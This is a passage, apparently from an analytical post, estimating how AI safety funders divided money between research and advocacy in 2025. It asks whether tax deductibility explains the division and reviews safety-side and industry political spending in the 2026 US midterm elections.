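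Advocacy by 501(c)(3) charities is the hardest category to measure. Two grants in the batch on Coefficient's list, to Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy, are described as advocacy in their titles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably gives a larger share of its money to advocacy, since Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. About $29 million of its 2025 grants went to AI work. Even if all of that paid for advocacy, it would be only about 5 percent of the year's $566 million.

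### Budgets of the 501(c)(4) groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that lobbies Congress on AI, is one of the few AI safety 501(c)(4) groups whose income is easy to trace. In 2023 it spent $23,064 and had no employees, according to Cause IQ, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Its income grew from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024 (Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*).

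Part of that money came from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a two-year, $3 million grant, which the forum post dates to August 2024. If the group received half of it in 2024, the grant supplied 29 percent of the group's income that year. Large funders can therefore support 501(c)(4) groups, though the post reports finding no other major grant of this kind from Open Philanthropy.

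Other groups were still short of money in late 2025. Eevee (2025) reproduced a list of lobbying groups and their finances in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were looking for donors. Encode had a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy charity, but was still raising money. Another forum user replied that the AI Policy Network had by then covered most of its 2026 budget.

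Public First Action is much larger than any of these groups. In April 2026 it had more than $50 million in cash, nearly ten times what Americans for Responsible Innovation raised in all of 2024, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer identified Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, as the group's largest disclosed individual donor. His donation and Anthropic's $20 million make up about a quarter of the $80 million the group said it had raised by June.

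### Lobbying by safety groups and by industry

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies on a larger scale than the Action Fund, which the forum post treats as the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) group in its lobbying comparison of $310,000 against more than $100 million. In a quarterly disclosure to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying expenses for July to September 2024 alone.

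Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, puts the group's lobbying since April 2024 at $2.81 million. That total may count some money twice. The group paid three outside firms $980,000, and organizations with their own lobbyists normally include such fees in their reported expenses. If Legis1 added the firms' income on top, the true total is about $1.83 million. The figures probably cover seven or eight quarters, so the group spent $0.9 million to $1.6 million a year, or three to five times as much as the Action Fund.

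It is debatable whether Americans for Responsible Innovation is an AI safety group. Its filings refer to the "responsible governance" of AI, and Legis1 places it between the industry and people who warn of existential risk. But the forum post counts Coefficient's grant to the group as a bet on safety advocacy, so leaving the group out of the lobbying comparison is inconsistent.

The industry total has different problems. The post's main figure, almost $92 million, covers only the first three quarters of 2025 and comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts the full-year total at almost $130 million. Both figures count what clients paid to outside lobbying firms for AI-related work.

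That method overstates AI lobbying in some ways. If a filing lists AI alongside taxes and trade, Bloomberg Government counts the whole fee. Its search terms also include "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". Many of the clients are not AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The total probably even includes what Americans for Responsible Innovation paid outside lobbying firms.

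The method leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, so in that respect it understates the industry's spending. Companies' own reports include those lobbyists but cover every issue they lobby on. Minkin (2025), in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, added up such reports for the campaign-reform group Issue One and found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million in the first half of 2025. The full-year total was $71 million, according to Particle News' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. That total includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, which spent much of the year trying to keep TikTok in the United States.

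A fairer comparison would combine the spending of the Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. The Center for AI Policy spent $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and the three groups together probably spent between $1.4 million and $2.1 million that year. The industry's lead is then between 34 to 1, using the eight companies' $71 million, and about 93 to 1, using the $130 million. The post's figures imply more than 300 to 1. Including smaller safety groups would narrow the gap slightly, but some may not appear in the records because organizations with in-house lobbyists need not report a quarter in which they spent less than $13,000, according to ProPublica.

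Not all AI companies lobby against safety rules. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on issues that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying disclosures list the issues but often omit the company's position. Cain Hillier examined AI lobbying reports for *Feeling the Elephant* and found it hard to draw confident conclusions from them, though he thinks they support the view that big technology companies dominate what congressional staff hear.

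The post's comparison of lobbying with research grants is even more uneven, because it sets one year of spending on one activity against grants that can cover an organization's whole budget for several years. FAR.AI's $28.7 million from Coefficient is more than 90 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying. Spread over three years, it would be $9.6 million a year, less than twice the 2024 income of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

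### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, compared research with advocacy by counting people instead of dollars. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

He took job titles from organizations' websites and LinkedIn. Titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" counted as research, and titles such as "government relations associate" and "communications director" counted as advocacy. He classified managers and support staff by the work they supported. He did not count technical safety researchers, government employees or most professors.

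Some of Green-Lowe's other choices also affect the ratio. He left out the ten people at his own organization because he expected it to close soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 64 researchers at three organizations in Britain, although much of their work applies to US policy. Including them would raise the ratio to 4.8. Researchers sometimes do advocacy themselves by briefing officials. To account for this, he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which gives a ratio of nearly 3 to 1.

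Green-Lowe had a stake in the result, since most large safety funders had turned his group down and he was arguing for more money for advocacy. He did not publish the list of names, but he offered to show it to people with specific questions. The method is simple enough for others to repeat, and no plausible change to it would give advocates a majority.

Advocates are also few compared with the lobbyists other interests employ. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, one in four, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. But that count includes people who raised AI in a single quarter among many other issues, while Green-Lowe counted full-time equivalents.

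The ratio for money may not match the ratio for staff. Technical research, which Green-Lowe excluded, needs expensive computing power, and Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to budget more for computing and salaries. Including technical work would therefore make the ratio in dollars much larger than 3.6 to 1. Within policy work, however, advocates' share of the money could be larger than their share of the staff, because an advocacy group can spend heavily on outside lobbyists and advertising without hiring anyone.

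### The likely split

The ranges below are rough estimates of how funders divided the $566 million in 2025.

| Use | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) groups | 1–4% | The low figure assumes only the 2024 income of Americans for Responsible Innovation; the high one assumes that all other groups together raised three times as much |
| Advocacy by 501(c)(3) charities | 0.5–6% | The low figure counts two Coefficient grants; the high one adds all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI money |
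| Policy research and training | 5–15% | Grant lists and Green-Lowe's headcount |
| Technical research, fieldbuilding and other work | 75–93% | The remainder |

Advocacy of both kinds therefore received between 2 and 10 percent of the money. Green-Lowe's headcount supports a figure near the low end. If each full-time position cost $250,000 a year, the advocates he counted would cost about $14 million, or 2.5 percent of the total, and the policy researchers about $51 million, or 9 percent. Advocacy's share could be above 10 percent if Longview's clients or other private donors gave heavily to it.

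In 2026 the share for 501(c)(4) groups is probably higher. Public First Action's $80 million alone is about 4 percent of the combined total of what the group had raised and what grantmakers expected to give that year, and some of it supports election work. Research grants have also grown quickly, so a larger share for politics would not mean research had lost money.

Better databases would narrow these ranges only a little. Manifund (2026) compiles one called Trace from grant lists, tax filings and other sources, but AI assigns most of its cause labels and some of its totals are guesses. It lists individual grants for only 9 percent of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million. General support grants can also pay for lobbying that the funder's records do not show.

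The largest gap in grant records concerns individual donors. Most of their gifts are private, so outsiders usually can't match a person's research gifts with their political gifts. Without that match, the records can show how much more money goes to research than to politics, but not whether a particular donor would have given more to politics without the deduction.

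## Whether deductibility explains the division

Several things besides deductibility could explain why lobbying and election work get so little AI safety money. The law may stop institutions from paying for politics. Funders may worry about their reputations, or fear that advocacy will backfire or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. They may also lack the political experience to judge advocacy groups, or think that research does more good.

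Any of these explanations could produce grant totals like those for 2025, so the totals alone are not enough to tell them apart. But they lead to different predictions about advocacy groups that are charities and about funders who have no deduction to gain.

| Explanation | Advocacy groups that are charities should be | Funders with no deduction to gain should |
|---|---|---|
| Tax price | As easy to fund as research | Not favor research |
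| Legal limits on foundations, donor-advised funds and matches | Nearly as easy to fund as research | Favor charities only if these limits apply to them |
| Concern for reputation | Short of money if controversial | Favor research |
| Fear of backfire or partisanship | Short of money unless cautious and bipartisan | Favor research |
| Lack of political expertise | Short of money | Favor research if researchers run them |
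| Judgment that research does more good | Short of money | Favor research |

### Advocacy groups that are charities

Michael Dickens, who pointed out in a comment on the forum post that charities can do advocacy, gave as examples the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade, PauseAI and, with some hesitation, Lightcone Infrastructure. He wrote that all of them needed funds, except perhaps MIRI. Donors can deduct gifts to such charities, and foundations, donor-advised funds and employer matches can all support them. If tax were the main obstacle, they should raise money about as easily as research groups do. Dickens thought the real problem was that most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. He agreed that 501(c)(4) groups face an extra legal disadvantage, but doubted that it mattered much in practice.

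The post's author replied that the gap is still widest at the 501(c)(4) boundary. A lobbying group largely cannot ask foundations and donor-advised funds for money, as an advocacy charity can, so an individual's gift to a lobbying group is harder to replace. The author admitted not knowing whether those institutions fund the charities on Dickens's list.

The 2025 estimates support Dickens's view. Advocacy by charities received between 0.5 and 6 percent of the money, and 501(c)(4) groups received between 1 and 4 percent. If access to deductions, foundations and matches were worth a great deal, advocacy charities should have received far more than 501(c)(4) groups. The ranges are too wide to show which received more, but both received much less than research did.

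His test has weaknesses. Nearly every nonprofit could use more money, and Dickens gave his impression rather than comparing budgets. Some of the charities he named also take unusually strong positions. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so a funder might reject it for that demand and still support milder advocacy. Not all lobbying groups are desperate for donations, either. ControlAI, which the post recommends, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

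### Funders with no deduction to gain

Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started in 2011. The couple could deduct money only when they paid it into the foundation, so choosing a research group over a lobbying group today brings them no further tax relief.

New gifts may not save Moskovitz and Tuna much tax either. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. A couple can deduct gifts of stock to a private foundation only up to 20 percent of their adjusted gross income each year, so they would need $5 billion of income to deduct $1 billion in one year. Moskovitz and Tuna's income is not public, but if it is well below that, giving another share of stock costs them the same whether it goes to the foundation or to a 501(c)(4) group.

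Coefficient can also fund 501(c)(4) groups, and in August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A private foundation that makes such a grant must have a written agreement that bars using the money for lobbying, which seems inconsistent with the grant's title, "general support". Coefficient may have used money from outside the foundation, or the agreement may have limited the grant to charitable work, and the law allows both.

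Jaan Tallinn, who funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone until 2026, is Estonian. His tax affairs are not public, but unless he has substantial US income, a US deduction is worth little or nothing to him. As a foreign national he can't give to American candidates, though he can pay for lobbying. If deductibility explains the division, he should be more willing than American donors to fund lobbying groups, and he seems to be. His fund supported the Center for AI Policy more than once, and a list of grants from one of its rounds includes the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. But Tallinn also openly favors restrictions on AI, which would explain the same grants.

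The fund's 2026 main round could help distinguish between these explanations. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of it and Moskovitz $29 million, according to Manifund. Both chose from the same applicants with advice from the same recommenders. If Tallinn paid for most of the lobbying grants, the difference would have to come from the two men's views, reputations or legal positions rather than the quality of the applicants.

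Several European funders also don't benefit from the US deduction. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis has British and Swedish arms, and the GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a German foundation. They mainly support research, governance work and training, much like American funders. This is evidence against the US deduction being the main cause of the division, but it is weak evidence because charity law in their own countries may also limit political spending.

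Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and the American foundation Schmidt Sciences together gave $484 million in 2025, or 86 percent of the total. Their donors would probably have paid no more tax if any of that money had gone to lobbying groups instead. The after-tax cost of giving matters more for Longview's clients who pay US tax and for individuals who give directly.

### Legal limits on institutions

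Legal limits could explain more of the gap than the price does. Suppose 90 percent of a field's money cannot go to 501(c)(4) groups, and donors split the rest evenly between those groups and charities. The 501(c)(4) groups would then receive 5 percent of the total, close to the high end of the 2025 estimate. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matches make up about 38 percent of all US giving. In AI safety, where a few institutions dominate, the share is much higher.

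These limits make some charitable funders cautious. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over policy-related grants and grants to individuals and companies.

But foundations can support advocacy through charities, which had not used up their lobbying allowances in 2025. Legal limits can explain why foundations avoid 501(c)(4) groups, but not why they give so little to charities that do similar work.

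The deduction may have had an indirect effect by giving donors a reason to put money into foundations. Donors can also have other reasons to do this. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson said they did it to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

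### Anthropic employees

Price and restriction probably matter most for Anthropic's employees. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It matches employees' gifts of stock with its own shares and works with donor-advised fund providers. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as AsiaOne reported.

Little of this wealth had reached donor-advised funds by early 2026. An adviser to AI safety donors, relying partly on private information, wrote that employees' funds were about to receive $250 million in cash from a sale of shares. Employees wanted to sell more through their funds, but the rules capped the amount. The adviser guessed that about 99 percent of the stock people thought these funds owned was only pledged to them.

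In the same sale, employees sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves, up to $10 million each. The adviser estimated that someone who sold the maximum would keep around $5 million after tax. Employees together therefore had perhaps $2.5 billion that they could legally spend on politics, ten times what went into their donor-advised funds. A lack of unrestricted money cannot explain low political giving by this group after the sale, although people may have had other plans for their first large payout.

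By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That is far less than $250 million, but the law limits a donor to $7,000 per candidate, so about 57 people giving one candidate the maximum would reach $401,250. The donor-advised funds will also support causes such as global health, so the two figures do not measure a choice between safety research and politics.

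Pledges restrict much more money than the funds held at that time. One employee wrote that they had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to 501(c)(3) charities, the largest share that the company would match. The employee now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the tax advantages and the match combined. The match may have influenced the pledge more than the deduction did, since the employee reported making little effort to reduce their taxes.

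The deduction probably matters less to the company's founders than to other employees. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. At the IPO price, the pledged stock is worth $112 billion, or about $16 billion each if they hold equal stakes. Suppose one founder gives the pledged stock to public charities over ten years, at $1.6 billion a year, and sells the remaining $4 billion at $400 million a year. With no other income, the founder could deduct $120 million a year under the 30 percent ceiling, or 7.5 percent of the gifts. An employee who sells $10 million of stock and gives away $2 million would be under the ceiling and could deduct nearly the whole gift.

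### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group that asked Congress to require licenses for the most advanced AI systems. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

Donors had eagerly given the group six-figure sums in 2024, but most refused in 2025. The tax treatment of those gifts was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the change. It could still have made the lost funding harder to replace, because a 501(c)(4) group has few other sources of money when its main donors leave.

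The former employee who estimated the share of giving unavailable to lobbying groups also wrote about the center's closure and blamed it partly on the center itself. The center had hired too quickly, which left some people in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. The employee at first blamed funders' opposition to advocacy, but gave more weight to the center's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. Other advocacy groups had started without such visible trouble raising money, which supports that view.

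The employee still thought funders expected too much of advocacy groups. Many funders wanted leaders with outstanding records because a weak group might use up the little time congressional staff have for AI. Bad advocacy could also lead Congress to pass a flawed law that would be hard to repeal, or it could make AI safety a partisan issue. The center had tried to reduce the risk of partisanship by building relationships with both parties.

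These fears apply to advocacy charities as much as to 501(c)(4) groups, so they fit Dickens's observation better than deductibility does. They also fit Coefficient's choice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is bipartisan. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is unusually friendly to advocacy, has become more careful. According to Manifund, the organization that runs the fund says it does not want to recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 it asked a panel of outside groups for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants with disputed benefits and harms.

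### Reputation and political identity

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains why the funder wants other donors to support work that it does not fund itself. The explanation does not mention tax. Its example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving also argues that it matters who funds a policy group. A right-of-center group benefits from recognizably right-of-center donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one funder. Such a group can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. This limits how much a dominant funder can give to policy groups, even without legal or tax obstacles.

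Benjamin Todd of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Coefficient had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Such think tanks are normally charities, so foundations can support them and donors can deduct gifts to them. Coefficient's reputation or political identity could therefore explain why it withdrew, but the tax price and legal limits cannot.

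Coefficient has reason to worry about how its policy grants look. Journalists have treated even its grants to RAND and other research institutions as an attempt to steer Washington's debate about AI. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest.

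### Political expertise and belief in research

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, offers a different explanation in his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argues that funders neglect advocacy because most of their staff are researchers and because they evaluate grants too informally.

To test the claim about staff, he examined public profiles of people who work on AI safety grants at five large funders. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 percent of one, for a total of five experts. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, or 3.8 for every political expert. For the field as a whole, he estimates about three governance researchers for every advocate.

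The similarity between the two ratios is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, because funders who already believed in research would naturally hire researchers. The count also leaves out the political experts whom funders consult, although Green-Lowe argues that many of these advisers are junior and easy to ignore. Coefficient hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. If Green-Lowe is right, advocacy's share of their grants should grow as such experts gain influence.

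The preference for research is also older than most of today's large grants. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which saw making advanced AI safe as largely a technical problem. They contrast this with climate change and animal welfare, which supporters presented early on as social problems. American donors to all these causes face the same tax rules, so the rules can't explain why AI safety began with a technical focus.

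Some funders also give direct reasons for thinking research has become more valuable. Coefficient Giving says advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, that it was slow to act on this, and that it was catching up in 2025. It does not dismiss advocacy, and says growing political interest in AI has led to many promising projects. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a funder's preference for research comes from careful comparison and how much from familiarity. Green-Lowe recommends written scoring rubrics for grants, which would make this easier to check if funders published them.

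### A rough estimate of the price effect

For a donor who deducts at 35 percent, ending the deduction would raise the price of a charitable dollar from 65 cents to a dollar, or by 54 percent. The French wealth tax study implies a cross-price elasticity of about 0.8. If that response simply grows in proportion to the price change, the increase in political giving is

0.8 × 54% ≈ 43%

In 2025, 501(c)(4) groups received an estimated 1 to 4 percent of $566 million, or about $6 million to $23 million. Everything else received 24 to 99 times as much. A 43 percent increase in funding for the 501(c)(4) groups would add between $2 million and $10 million and lower that ratio to between 17 and 69.

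Ending the deduction would also reduce charitable giving. With an own-price elasticity of −0.6, giving would fall by 23 percent, and the ratio would be between 13 and 53. Both calculations favor the tax explanation by treating all the money as coming from donors who deduct at 35 percent. Funders who probably had no deduction to gain supplied 86 percent of the money.

The French estimate may be too low for AI safety donors. Many of them own stock, and donors who give stock can deduct its full value and pay no capital gains tax, which UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* calls a double benefit. For zero-basis stock, ending the deduction would raise the price of giving a dollar to charity from 41.2 to 76.2 cents, or by 85 percent. AI safety donors may also switch more readily than French households, because they can see research and lobbying as two ways to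 the same goal. In France, gifts to charities that still had generous tax relief responded three to four times as strongly as political gifts did.

The table shows how these changes affect the result if charitable giving stays the same.

| Assumption | Increase in political giving | Resulting share for 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|---|
| French response, cash gifts | 43% | 1.4–5.6% |
| French response, zero-basis stock | 68% | 1.7–6.5% |
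| Four times the French response, cash gifts | 173% | 2.7–10.2% |
| Four times the French response, zero-basis stock | 272% | 3.6–13.4% |

Even under the last set of assumptions, everything else would receive more than six times as much as the 501(c)(4) groups. The price of giving therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

All four rows involve larger increases in the price of charity than the French data, where the price rose by at most 36 percent. The French estimate is also imprecise about the size of gifts, and France subsidizes and caps political gifts, so American donors could respond differently. Ending the deduction would leave donors with less money to give to anything.

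A percentage increase is also a poor guide to giving in a young field. If few lobbying groups exist, donors may not find one they trust, so the immediate response to a change in the price of giving will be small. Over ten years, new groups could form and donors' advisers could learn to judge them, so the long-run response could be much larger than the French study suggests.

The calculation also leaves out how the deduction encourages people to put money into foundations and donor-advised funds before deciding what to support. The French study does not measure this effect, because its households could choose between charity and politics each time they gave.

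## Safety donors in the 2026 US elections

People who worry about AI gave tens of millions of dollars to political groups and candidates before the November 2026 midterm elections, none of it tax-deductible. These donations help show how much the lack of a deduction reduces political giving.

### What the $48 million covers

In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Axios, October 14), Curi (2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favor AI regulation. The total includes gifts from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Curi does not say who compiled the figures or mention Public First Action, the best-funded safety group.

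The $48 million total almost certainly includes spending by Public First Action's super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that these committees and Leading the Future's together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), using data from Transformer's campaign finance tracker, gives $27.9 million as the whole-cycle spending of all industry-side committees, including Leading the Future's. Public First's committees must therefore have spent at least about $23 million in the primaries alone. Other safety committees spent at most $22 million by early November, so if the total excluded Public First, at least $26 million of it would have to be gifts to candidates. That is implausible, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had given candidates only about $1.2 million by the end of March.

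The $48 million total probably doesn't include Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. Those gifts come to $40 million, and adding Guardrails' $11.7 million would exceed the total. Anthropic also barred Public First Action from spending the money on elections.

Not all of the $48 million came from people who fear catastrophe. According to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026), Guardrails started in June with $5 million from tech workers and unions. Gage classes Guardrails as "AI populist" and says this faction objects to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself.

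### Gifts from Anthropic and Dario Amodei

In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action. It said the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The company had first disclosed a restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the earlier gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

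The restricted money could still help the group's election work indirectly. Many advisers believe a 501(c)(4) group may devote almost half of its spending to elections. If so, each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. It can also be hard to distinguish public education from campaigning. Transformer describes an advertisement in which the group praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked New Jersey voters to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as election work under IRS rules, because it did not tell people how to vote.

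Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to one of Public First's super PACs (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*; Sledge). For the same after-tax cost, a top-bracket donor could have given a charity about $1.54 million in cash. The equivalent gift may have been smaller for Amodei if his gifts of stock already exceed the annual limit on deductions.

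### Gifts to candidates from AI company staff

Staff at AI companies also gave hard money, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which tracked donations in FEC filings through March 2026.

| | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Total given to campaigns | More than $880,000 | More than $300,000 |
| Number of gifts | 302 | 162 |

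About 70 Anthropic donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each. Their two favorite candidates were Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass a similar law in California and received more than $110,000. At OpenAI, many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

The median gift from Anthropic staff was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. People who wanted to give more had to support more candidates. The largest donor gave over $146,000, enough to give about 21 candidates $7,000 each. Employees had also given $119,019 to AnthroPAC, a committee Anthropic set up in April that can give to candidates in both parties.

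A safety donor who gave $7,000 to Bores could have provided about $21,500 to a research charity at the same personal cost by using a tax deduction and a 1:1 employer match. Some of these donors may already have used their whole match, but the lack of tax relief clearly did not stop them from giving.

The filings omit people who gave a campaign less than $200, and they list one person's $17,500 under OpenAI although that person had moved to Anthropic in 2024. These flaws are small. The figures also stop seven months before the election, which is a bigger limitation.

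### Donors' reasons

Many donors said they were responding to the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He thought crypto companies had gained too much influence over candidates in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. Other donors told her they were less concerned with party and specific policies than with the risk that industry spending would silence candidates.

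Public First Action's fundraising fits this explanation. According to Axios, $20 million of the $80 million that the group reported at the end of June had arrived in the previous ten days. The group's organizers credited a backlash against industry spending on races such as Bores's primary, which took place during those ten days. None of the $20 million came from Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) gave a similar reason for its first gift, writing that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations that opposed AI safeguards. In July it cited the growing abilities of AI models, including its own, and said it wanted to draw more attention to the policy debate. Transformer suggests that effective altruism also influenced the staff who gave hard money, because it encourages people to give where they expect to do the most good.

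None of these donors mentioned tax, but that is weak evidence that tax didn't matter. Reporters interviewed people who had decided to give to politics, so anyone who chose a research charity for the deduction would not appear in these stories.

### Industry-backed committees

Leading the Future, the main opponent of these groups, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios.

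Curi reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The gift's tax treatment had not changed.

Other companies and investors funded separate committees. Meta paid for super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google backed one focused on California's legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. The estimate counts Anthropic as part of the industry, so it does not measure opposition to safety rules.

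Leading the Future spent much less than it raised. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Two snapshots of Transformer's tracker show that safety committees overtook the industry's. Gage gives the November figures, which include populist groups such as Guardrails on the safety side.

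| Super PAC spending on elections | Mid-April 2026 | November 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety side | $3.56 million | $44.4 million |
| Industry side | $8.15 million | $27.9 million |
| Total | $11.71 million | $72.3 million |

The writer Molly White, who runs another tracker, puts the total at $79 million. Both figures could still change, because committees had until December 3 to report on the last weeks of the campaign.

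### Wins and losses

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

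Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), flipping more than 40 House seats. Gage lists the following general election results for the two main networks, leaving out most of Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |

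All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. Party therefore explains these results better than AI money does. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

In the general election, Guardrails opposed five candidates and Tomorrow Together, another populist group, opposed six. One was on both lists, and all ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats.

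The shared target was Jon Husted, a Republican who lost Ohio's Senate race to Sherrod Brown. The crypto industry had spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White also explains that a committee's overall win rate can mislead because it includes races in which the committee backed a favorite. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

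Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race also failed. Its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, where her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Public opinion could therefore have hurt industry-backed candidates even if safety groups had spent nothing.

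### What the surge implies about price

The tax price of a political gift stayed at one dollar throughout the cycle, so it cannot explain the surge. The 2025 tax law did raise the price of giving to charity. For a top-bracket donor above the new floor, it rose from 63 to 65 cents per dollar, or about 3 percent. At the French cross-price elasticity of 0.8, that would raise political giving by about 2.5 percent. If the floor eliminated a donor's whole deduction, the price would have risen by 59 percent and political giving by about 47 percent.

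Safety committees' spending, by contrast, increased more than twelvefold between April and November. Part of that increase occurred because committees usually spend most heavily near elections. But donors in the field also had hardly any election committees to give to before this cycle. Sledge dates the first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, to August 2025, and Public First's network followed a few months later.

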